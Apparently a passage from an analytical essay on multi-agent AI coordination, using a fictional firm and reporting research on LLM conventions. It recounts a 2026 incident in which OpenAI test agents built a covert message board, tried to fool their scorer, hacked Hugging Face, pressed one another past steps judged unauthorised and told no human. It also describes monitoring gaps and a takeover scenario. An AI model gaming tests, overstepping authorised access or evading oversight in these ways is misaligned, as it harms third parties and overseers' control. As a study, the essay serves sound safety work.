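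Most of this evidence concerns several copies of similar models working on the same problem, whereas Orrin's forecaster, pricing tool and purchasing agent have different information and different powers. The measurements give Orrin little reason to buy five more purchasing agents, but they don't undermine its reason for connecting the components it has. They also suggest that a firm might eventually replace all these components with one strong agent that has all the tools, which would put even more of the planning and memory in one place.

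### Services without a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not take the form of a single agent. He pointed out that AI research and development produces systems for particular tasks. If AI increasingly automates that work, people could eventually get any service they want, including the development of new services. He called this "comprehensive AI services". A service that designs bridges would have a limited task, time and budget, and would not need the goal of getting the bridge built. Drexler denied that a collection of such services amounts to one agent maximising a utility function, even if together they can do everything such an agent could.

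He also thought that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. Important decisions often take weeks, which leaves managers time to ask AI services for options, have other services criticise them, and choose for themselves. In his more recent essays, including *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he extends this view to language models. He compares large AI projects to existing institutions, where some teams propose plans, others look for faults, and a decision-maker releases money in stages. On this view, orchestration lets people use highly capable AI without creating a system that wants to keep running.

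Part of the opposing argument predates Drexler's report. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise, because a person who has to approve every step slows the work down, and a system that can choose its own actions can also choose what to learn from. Memory and lasting goals seem to offer similar advantages. If Orrin's orchestrator started each Monday with an empty memory, it would repeat its mistakes with the same suppliers. A three-month project to replace a major supplier also needs someone or something to keep track of the goal between sessions. Drexler would let a person do this, but a competitor might save money by letting the software do it.

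Drexler's main claim is about what people *could* build, while his critics are mostly concerned with what people *will* build, so the two sides are partly addressing different questions. Current systems give considerable support to Drexler's claim. Gao and colleagues tested orchestrators that weren't allowed to solve tasks or use tools themselves and had to delegate to a fixed pool of other models. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, the system averaged 50.5 on eight kinds of task, while the best model from the pool scored 24.4 working alone. The subagents existed only for their subtasks and needed no lasting goals. The comparison doesn't hold the amount of computation constant, but it does show temporary services doing together what none of them did alone.

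However, results in the same experiment depended heavily on one planner. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30b, as the orchestrator and the same pool of subagents, the average score was only 25.2. The choice of orchestrator changed the average score by about 25 points, so a firm that wanted good results would have strong reasons to keep a good one and build around it. This contrasts with Drexler's picture, which suggests capability spread across many services, any of which people could replace.

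The evidence on memory favours Drexler's critics. Gao and colleagues extracted lessons from past jobs, including notes on which models were good at what, and gave them to the orchestrator at the start of new jobs, which improved results across several kinds of task. Long-term memory was also one of the three sources of improvement in Lin and colleagues' automated search. Products already include such memory. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex has agents maintain a memory that carries over between sessions. A system that remembers which plans succeeded can repeat them, however success was defined, even though none of these memories amounts to a goal.

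Some products also use lasting goals. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026) lists the tools available to the main agent in Kimi Code, a scaffold for programming. One creates "a durable goal that persists across turns", and another schedules instructions to run later or at regular intervals. Others show the current goal and set hard limits on the turns, tokens or time used to pursue it. A written goal with such limits is close to what Drexler recommends, because a person can read it, change it or let it expire. But the agent can use all of these tools, including the one that sets the limits.

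So useful systems do seem to tend to have memory and some persistence, as the critics expected, though so far in a form that people can inspect. It matters a great deal who has to act for the goal to continue. Orrin's director now has to type an instruction every Monday, and can change it each time. If the firm replaced this with a durable goal and a weekly schedule, the system would carry on unless the director remembered to step in.

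## How agents coordinate when nobody directs them

An orchestrator can steer a system, but components can also coordinate without one, because each reacts to a few others and these reactions add up.

Suppose Orrin's purchasing agent is one of 1,000 agents that wholesalers and suppliers use to email one another, and urgent orders have no standard label. Some agents write "rush" in the subject line and the rest write "priority". Each week every agent looks at three random emails and adopts the label that appears on at least two. If a share *p* of the agents writes "rush", the chance that an agent adopts "rush" is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The first term is the chance of seeing three "rush" emails, and the second is the chance of seeing exactly two.

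If 55% of agents write "rush" at the start, the expected share rises to 57.5% after one week, 73.7% after four and 99.9% after eight. While the split is close to even, the lead grows by about half each week. From an exact tie, chance would soon give one label a small lead, which would then grow in the same way, so another thousand agents with the same rule might all end up writing "priority". The lead grows because each agent copies a majority. If each agent copied a single random email instead, the share would stay at 55% on average and change only by chance.

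No agent in this example has any information about the whole group, and none aims at uniformity.

### A naming convention among 24 agents

Language models do something similar without a copying rule. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used the naming game, in which two players try to pick the same name. The groups usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Software paired agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt didn't mention a wider group, so the agents had no instruction to seek general agreement.

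The groups still agreed on a letter. With three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the agents were using the same letter by the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at about the same speed.

The groups also favoured some letters over others. In one test, where the only choices were Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance, yet groups of these agents leaned towards M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the model responds to a record of playing both letters. Agents that had played Q against M and then M against Q, failing both times, chose Q next in 45.1% of cases. Agents that had failed in the reverse order, playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next in 84.8%. A model that treated the letters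 alike would have produced the same figure for both. By the third encounter, agents were choosing M 56.3% of the time overall, and each success with M made the next more likely.

The group's bias is already present in each agent's responses to particular histories, but a test with an empty memory misses it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory. With two words and five remembered encounters, there are only 1,365 such memories. They then used those figures to simulate whole groups, and the results closely matched groups of live models. Someone could therefore have predicted the group's choice by studying one agent, provided they gave it the memories it would form in the group. For Orrin, this is a reason to test components with months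 of accumulated notes and not only as they come from the vendor.

The shortcut also let Flint and colleagues vary the size of the group, from two agents to a million, according to a statement by Quadir for City St George's, University of London. When the choice was between "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. Someone who tested a group of five and deployed a group of fifty could therefore get the opposite result.

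Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions. They started with groups whose members remembered only agreeing on one letter, then added agents that always used the other. To overturn the convention, these committed agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter they promoted. The 2% figure comes from groups of 48, where it amounts to a single agent. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of 25%, but the range for language models is too wide for any single percentage to be much use as a safety margin.

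### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed the rewards and the memory in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They gave each agent one of two arbitrary options, with equal numbers holding each at the start. Software then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The prompt did not mention agreement. Because models tend to favour some words, such as "yes" over "no", the researchers used single letters as the options and had the software randomly swap them between turns.

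With nine of the ten models, one formula approximately described how agents chose:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *m* is the first option's lead, meaning its supporters minus the other option's, divided by the size of the group, and *P* is the chance that an agent picks the first option. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of a group supports the first option, so that *m* = 0.2. With *β* = 0.5, an agent picks that option 55% of the time and the lead shrinks. With *β* = 3, an agent picks it 77% of the time and the lead grows. Small leads grow only when *β* is above 1, and for such leads the rule with three emails behaves like a *β* of 1.5.

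Unanimity requires a stronger force, because a few agents will otherwise keep choosing the minority option at random. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that *β* must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that, the expected time to reach full agreement grows exponentially with the size of the group. For most models *β* also falls as the group grows, so at some size it drops below the level needed:

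| Model | Size at which agreement fails |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest group tested |

More capable models generally followed the majority more closely. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The group size limit for reaching agreement grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These models are all at least two years old, so the limits may well be higher for current ones.

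A re-analysis, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), attributes the limit to how agents read the list. Agents followed a three-quarters majority at every group size, but their response to a slim majority weakened in larger groups. Poor counting doesn't seem to fully explain this, because De Marzo and colleagues found no major loss of accuracy when they asked models simply to count entries in longer lists.

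The evidence is thinner for the largest groups. The measured time to agreement comes from one run for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents and from three runs for 500. De Marzo and colleagues compare their limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain informal groups of up to about 200, but people in such groups have relationships to keep up, whereas each agent got a complete written list of everyone's position. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment didn't test whether agents could divide up work or resist a wrong majority. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

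The list probably also explains why these agents didn't need memory. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) ran a naming game in groups of ten where each agent met at most one partner per round. None of the 45 runs without memory ended in agreement. With memory, all the groups agreed at some point, though with one model, Qwen2.5-14B, only 6 of 18 runs ended in full agreement. A list of everyone's current choices largely replaces memory because it carries the results of earlier turns forward. Orrin's shared notes could do the same for components without memory.

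### Who meets whom

Few real systems let every agent interact with every other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the recorded choices of the same four models. In the sparsest network, each agent had four fixed neighbours. Agents based on one of the models, QwQ-32B, took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to reach agreement in that network as when any agent could interact with any other. With 16 neighbours each, they took at most 1.8 times as long, so a modest number of extra connections removed most of the delay.

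Limiting contact sometimes helped agents agree. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement in fully mixed groups of 1,000 or more, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, the agents no longer agreed. Lasting local ties seem to let small clusters settle on a word, which can then spread.

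Network structure mattered most when a committed minority tried to overturn a convention. On a network where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed was 16% when they were placed at random, 35% when they held the least connected positions, and 3% when they held the best connected ones. An attacker could do this without breaking into any existing agent or sending it false data. At Orrin, nearly everything passes through the reviewer and the shared memory, so a fixed habit in either could spread much more easily than one in the forecaster.

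Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, seems to contradict this. He measured how eight small models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then used the results to simulate 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the agents' final confidence, which depended instead on the wording of the messages and a steady drift in each model's responses. A drift of one percentage point per round raises average confidence from 50% to 90% in 40 rounds. With four of the models, groups became confident in false claims.

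The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Passaro and colleagues found that the network of who talks to whom had large effects on how fast a group settled and how easily someone could move it. But in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. The network therefore seems to have less effect on what a group settles on than on its speed and vulnerability.

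### Agreement without useful work

Choosing the same letter is about the easiest form of coordination, because an agent only has to match what others do. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested harder forms by dividing the data for a problem among 2 to 100 agents and letting them decide what to share and with whom. The tasks ranged from easier ones, such as finding the largest number in all the agents' lists, to the hardest, such as combining all the lists into one sorted list. Every agent then had to submit the complete answer.

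Across 1,620 runs, DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three models, had an average success rate of 36.9%. Its rate was 62% on the easiest tasks and 12% on the hardest, where success fell to zero with 50 or more agents. The agents exchanged many messages and often organised them sensibly, for example by sending everything to one member. They mostly failed when they had to combine what they had received. When Liu and colleagues gave the whole problem to a single agent, it did much better, so the difficulty of the problems wasn't the main obstacle. All three models are open-weight and date from 2025, and current models might do considerably better. The result still shows that frequent communication is poor evidence that a group is capable.

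Agents outside the laboratory don't always converge either. Moltbook is a social network used by hundreds of thousands of AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tracked what they wrote and whom they influenced. The average content of posts stabilized quickly, but individual agents stayed diverse, no agent kept its influence for long, and no stable consensus formed. The paper attributes this to the lack of a shared social memory. Moltbook's agents run on different models with different instructions, which could also explain much of why they behaved differently from groups of identical agents choosing between two options.

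*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that agents coordinate when they share a task with real consequences. It contrasts Moltbook with the OpenAI agents that set up a message board in July 2026 while working on a hard evaluation. But the agents in *Silo-Bench* also shared a task, and they failed. A shared task may be necessary but not sufficient for this kind of coordination. The OpenAI agents were probably also much more capable.

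### Telling a habit from a goal

A convention is a regular pattern in a group's behavior. It is evidence of a goal only if the group also adjusts to keep producing some outcome when circumstances change. Most of these experiments weren't designed to test whether groups adjust in this way.

| Study | What disturbed the group | Did the group restore its earlier state? |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues, two meaningless options | Nothing | Not tested |
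| Flint and colleagues, group size | Nothing | Not tested |
| Ashery and colleagues, naming game | Committed agents, who stayed | Not tested, only how much pressure it withstood |
| Passaro and colleagues, networks | Committed agents, who stayed | Not tested, only how much pressure it withstood |

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test of recovery in a later paper, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They replaced the meaningless letters with real opinions, added stubborn agents to groups of 50, and later removed them. In one experiment, the group initially favoured classifying people by the gender they identify with rather than by biological sex. Adding 35 stubborn agents reversed that preference, and it stayed reversed after they left. In another, the group initially favoured renewable energy. It took 225 stubborn agents to change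 that, and the group returned to its original view once they had gone.

A small change to the earlier formula accounts for both results. An agent's chance of choosing the first opinion becomes ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}, where *h* is the agents' own bias towards it. If *h* is large, the group always returns to the opinion its members favour. If *h* is small and *β* is above 1, the group can stay with either opinion. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.25, an agent facing an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 73% of the time, but a group that starts out firmly on the second can stay there for a very long time, with about 90% of its members supporting it. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the 100 pairs of opinions fell in the range where a group can get stuck like this.

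Neither result is evidence of a system-level goal. The first group returned to renewable energy because each member already leaned that way, so its recovery is predictable from the members' individual leanings. The group that stayed with its new opinion shows even less sign of a goal, since it held that opinion much as it had held the old one. A group pursuing the original outcome would have returned to it.

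Groups can also recover when their members change. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) replaced some agents partway through a game in which each agent decided how much to contribute, and measured both the contributions and what agents expected of one another. The group tended to recover even when hostile newcomers replaced the members with the highest reputation, though less smoothly. This resilience doesn't require a goal, because newcomers only have to learn from the agents who remain.

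A stronger test would be to block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the group finds another. Suppose the suppliers' email software starts deleting "rush" from subject lines. If the label is only a habit, agents will keep typing it to no effect. If they start to convey urgency in another way, such as by giving false delivery dates, something is pursuing faster service. But that might still be each agent acting separately, because each has instructions to get goods on time. Telling the difference would require comparing the group with its members acting alone, and the statistical test in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* is an attempt at something close to this. None of the experiments on conventions included such an obstacle, but the imagined case of Orrin's shrinking orders does, in the form of the lower threshold for human review.

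A habit can still be hard to correct. If Orrin's components have all learned to word their proposals so that the reviewer approves them, replacing the purchasing agent will probably achieve little, because the new one will read the same notes and copy the same wording. To break the habit, the managers would have to change enough of the system at once, and Passaro and colleagues' results suggest starting with the reviewer and the shared memory.

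## The July 2026 incident in which isolated OpenAI agents formed an organisation

Orrin's components share a memory because someone at the firm installed one. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a place to leave each other messages, and within three days hundreds of them were working on joint projects with coordinators, owners and rules.

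*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organised. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them read the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, which also produced a longer technical report.

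### From a request for help to a joint project

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was given a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each on its own task. Some tasks had no solution by mistake. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

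Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass instead of stopping and reporting the problem. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents to be persistent, and some of them had enough computing budget to run for days. While searching, they noticed that other agents were using the same service to download software. Late on 8 July, one of them used that service to post a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board.

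Other agents had started a separate board about five hours before the first request, so that request wasn't a one-time chance event. The earlier board never became as popular.

The agents soon had the answers to their tasks. However, they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got those answers, so they looked for a general way to fool it, which would help every agent, whatever its task. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the answers they already had.

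The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part, and about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents were trying to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that most of them were mainly trying to learn about the scorer.

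### Coordinators, owners and vetoes

About ten hours after the first request, a new agent found the board. It had the same impossible task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget. The founding agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and divided the work on the scorer among other agents.

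Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as others became more prominent. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, so the coordinator also influenced agents it hadn't messaged itself. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it, which is compatible with a true share of about 17% to 48%.

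The coordinator was an orchestrator that nobody had appointed. Unlike Orrin's orchestrator, it couldn't control what the other agents could see or do, and they could ignore it. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. From 7 to 13 July, the agents shared information or ideas in about 37,400 messages and asked for something in 19,300, while only 3,800 messages were explicitly about coordination, such as assignments and requests to wait.

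The agents divided up the work. Some investigated possible weaknesses, some searched for login details, and others handled communication. They called each part a "lane", and newcomers often joined one without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task.

They also developed conventions, and one that spread was the use of personal mailboxes on the board. An agent created the first mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, made another because the main list of messages had become too long, and its collaborators began to use it. A later agent saw one of these mailboxes and copied the idea, and its own mailbox eventually received 124 entries. Unlike the letters in the naming game, mailboxes were useful in themselves, so agents had a reason to adopt them besides matching one another.

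The rules for shared resources were more elaborate. Agents used "HOLD" to tell others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal. Some files had an owner, and only that owner could change them. In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared and its owner wasn't answering. Another agent on the team had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when no one vetoed. The owner later returned and thanked it.

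On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered something nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that a message comes from whoever holds a particular key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Agents that discovered the board later also adopted the practice.

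### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. The coordinator often assigned another agent to recruit volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. The recruiters could be pushy. When one agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours, another told it that its score was already lost, that the results would save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but it appears to have decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that it did.

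On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes while volunteers were trying a risky experiment. No more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators suspect that the volunteers crashed their own runs, but didn't have time to check.

By taking these risks, the group got information that a single agent could hardly have obtained. An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so only the other agents on the board could learn what happened next. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. This is good evidence of an emergent capability, in Hammond and colleagues' sense. But the group hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and the investigators find it hard to tell how much of the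 coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Many of the volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, which makes their sacrifices less surprising. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In terms of the biologists' rule for when helping can evolve, the helpers had almost nothing to lose. Agents with more to lose sometimes refused. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from it minutes before submitting its own answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high for the little the group would learn.

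### Where the organisation broke down

One agent proposed something risky, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten shared files even though it had placed a hold on them. A third complained that one agent's programs were blocking everyone else's work and that this agent had "ignored our pause requests". One agent also wrongly predicted when a technical disruption would occur, which led others to rush their plans.

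Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that paused because it considered the next step unauthorised. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as permission and continued. It might have stopped if it had been alone, since it had already judged the step unauthorised.

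The group also sometimes restrained its members. One agent that wanted to email the owner of a dataset asked the others for consent and dropped the idea after a veto on ethical grounds. Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But none of them told a human. A search of the records found three to six agents that considered doing so, but none that tried.

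### How people noticed, and how it ended

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour before July. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training in May, and later that month an internal team observed an agent using a message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents taking the same test and using an improvised board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this alert among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

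On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service over the next two days, which happened to erase the board. According to the company, the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

The training of the individual agents explains this more simply than a collective goal does, although the agents looked like a group recovering from a disturbance, which would be some evidence of such a goal. OpenAI had trained the main model while agents were using the earlier board, and in rare cases that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Each new agent therefore probably started with some tendency to look for one, which erasing the messages did not change.

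Most of the second group's activity ended without OpenAI deciding to stop it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know which one. Activity on the board fell sharply, but this is weak evidence that the organisation needed its coordinators, because so many other agents stopped at the same moment.

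Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach publicly on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were responsible until after another security alert on 19 July. By then, agents had gained extensive access to OpenAI's systems. Staff began stopping the tests that day, linked them to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, and announced the connection on 21 July. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model.

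OpenAI had a system that could probably have raised the alarm earlier. It uses AI to check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company was running it on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, but the company had also used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who investigated the alert in June let the test continue.

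### A shared goal or a new one

The agents fall well short of a major transition. They could work on their tasks without the group, and tens of thousands of other agents never joined it. The group also didn't reproduce, since OpenAI launched every agent that became a member. The closest biological comparison is probably the slime mould, which hasn't completed a transition either.

The agents had fairly little conflict, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. This cooperation needs little explanation beyond the agents' similarity and training. About 95% of them were copies of one model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also trained the main model to work with other agents, and thinks the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training.

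The agents' reasons for joining the attack help to show whether the group had a system-level goal. The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several reasons:

| Reason in the agent's own reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
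| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Almost all of the agents wanted something that might help them pass, and most had that aim before they found the board. The incident looks much more like many components sharing a goal and cooperating than like a system with a goal that none of its components has. Reading the reasoning of a few agents would have revealed what the group was trying to do.

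The best evidence that the group had a goal beyond passing is that some agents drifted away from their tasks. OpenAI reports that they stopped considering what would help them pass and began to collect access, login details and other abilities that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI also lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns behind the incident. If the group had kept collecting access after doing so could no longer help any agent pass, that would be a reason to think the group had a goal of its own.

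The little evidence on this suggests the opposite. The main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when its agents found no sign of this. However, its record ends soon afterwards, so it might have run out of budget. A better test would be to give a single agent the same notes, budget and access. If it also started to collect login details for later use, the tendency would come from the model rather than the group.

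After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during this kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold (the software surrounding the model). The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary products would behave this way, but it is still evidence of what such agents can organise.

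### How far to trust the account

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, which was far more text than they could read. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These AI analysts made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, and could not rule out that the analysts had lied to them.

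This affects some findings much more than others. The message count comes from a copy of the board itself. The investigators also traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, which is strong evidence that their records were nearly complete. The estimate that one coordinator sent 10% of assignments is weaker, because it combines two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment. The accounts of motives and sacrifices are weaker still, since AI analysts selected and summarised many of them. The investigators searched specifically for joint projects and team structures, but didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis.

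OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates it covered, which exclude the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They had no access to the main model, so they couldn't rerun any part of the incident. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future influenced their judgement. None of this gives much reason to doubt that the agents organised, but it leaves uncertain how well organised they were.

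### Swarm, tribe or warning

In the *Fortune* article *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents were a tribe, not a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours without a leader or a shared script. A tribe has common norms, ideals that motivate sacrifice, and institutions that preserve knowledge. Morris finds all three in the incident and thinks they appeared in the same order as in human evolution, but much faster.

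The distinction is useful, because the rules about ownership and the spread of signed messages don't look like simple reactions to neighbours. The comparison with human evolution is less convincing, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of vetoes, deadlines and signatures, so these agents didn't need to invent them. Morris also says that the agents were "becoming conscious of themselves as a community" and altered records to present themselves favourably. Agents did write about a "collective", but that isn't evidence of consciousness, and the investigators found that the tampering was almost always aimed at the automated scorer.

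*The Crowd in the Machine* emphasises the agents' shared task. The high proportion of impossible tasks supports that emphasis but doesn't explain why the agents were so willing to help one another. *The Hermon Moment* more cautiously describes shifting goals without corporate agency. This is close to what the evidence supports, although most of the apparent shift could still be individual agents looking for new ways to pass.

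Cotra, one of the investigators, is much more alarmed. Speaking for herself, she has said that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her reason is that earlier cases typically involved one agent exploiting a faulty test, whereas this one involved over a thousand agents working for days on a common plan. She thinks another jump of this size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden group inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months. Such a group might then recruit newer models and disable the systems that monitor it.

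She accepts that the July agents made little effort to hide from people. She also had no direct evidence that agents wanted a permanent foothold, so her argument extrapolates from a few cases. The later steps in her scenario require people to keep supplying the compromised systems with computing power and handing work over to them. In July, OpenAI's business didn't depend on the agents finishing their test, and staff had blocked all new runs by the day after the final alert.

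## How dependence makes a system hard to correct

Orrin Supply couldn't switch off its shared memory as easily as OpenAI could stop its July agents, because Orrin's other components work from the notes stored there.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing a component costs Orrin 1 unit of money and disruption, plus 0.5 for each other component that relies on it. When two components rely on the shared memory, removing it costs 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 units. The firm then adds tools for invoices, returns, delivery routes and other tasks, and each one reads the notes in the memory because they are available. Once twenty components rely on the memory, removing it costs 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 units, though the memory works as it did before.

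Suppose the managers discover that the notes are steering orders away from human review, and estimate the harm at 5 units. Removing the memory is worth it with seven dependants, when it costs 4.5 units, but not with nine, when it costs 5.5. The purchase that makes removal no longer worthwhile could be a cheap tool for chasing late invoices. Whoever buys the tool benefits straight away, while whoever later wants to remove the memory bears the extra half unit of cost.

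The effort of removing components grows even faster when they rely on one another. Removing five such components one at a time takes 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 10 units of effort. Removing 21 takes 126 units, so about four times as many components take more than twelve times as much effort to remove.

Real costs could be lower than this if another vendor sells a compatible replacement, since the dependants could then carry on as before. They could also be much higher, because the fixed cost of 1 unit assumes that someone at Orrin still knows how to do the work by hand. A firm can lose that knowledge by accident, much as bacteria inside a host lose genes they no longer need.

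People can depend on something and still control it. Orrin can't do without electricity, but its managers still decide what to use it for. They can also usually correct a component without removing it, by changing a setting or rewriting an instruction. Dependence leads to loss of control when these smaller corrections stop working and the only one left, removing the component, is too disruptive for anyone to accept. Lowering the threshold for human review was a smaller correction that failed, because the orders shrank again afterward.

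### When institutions stop needing people

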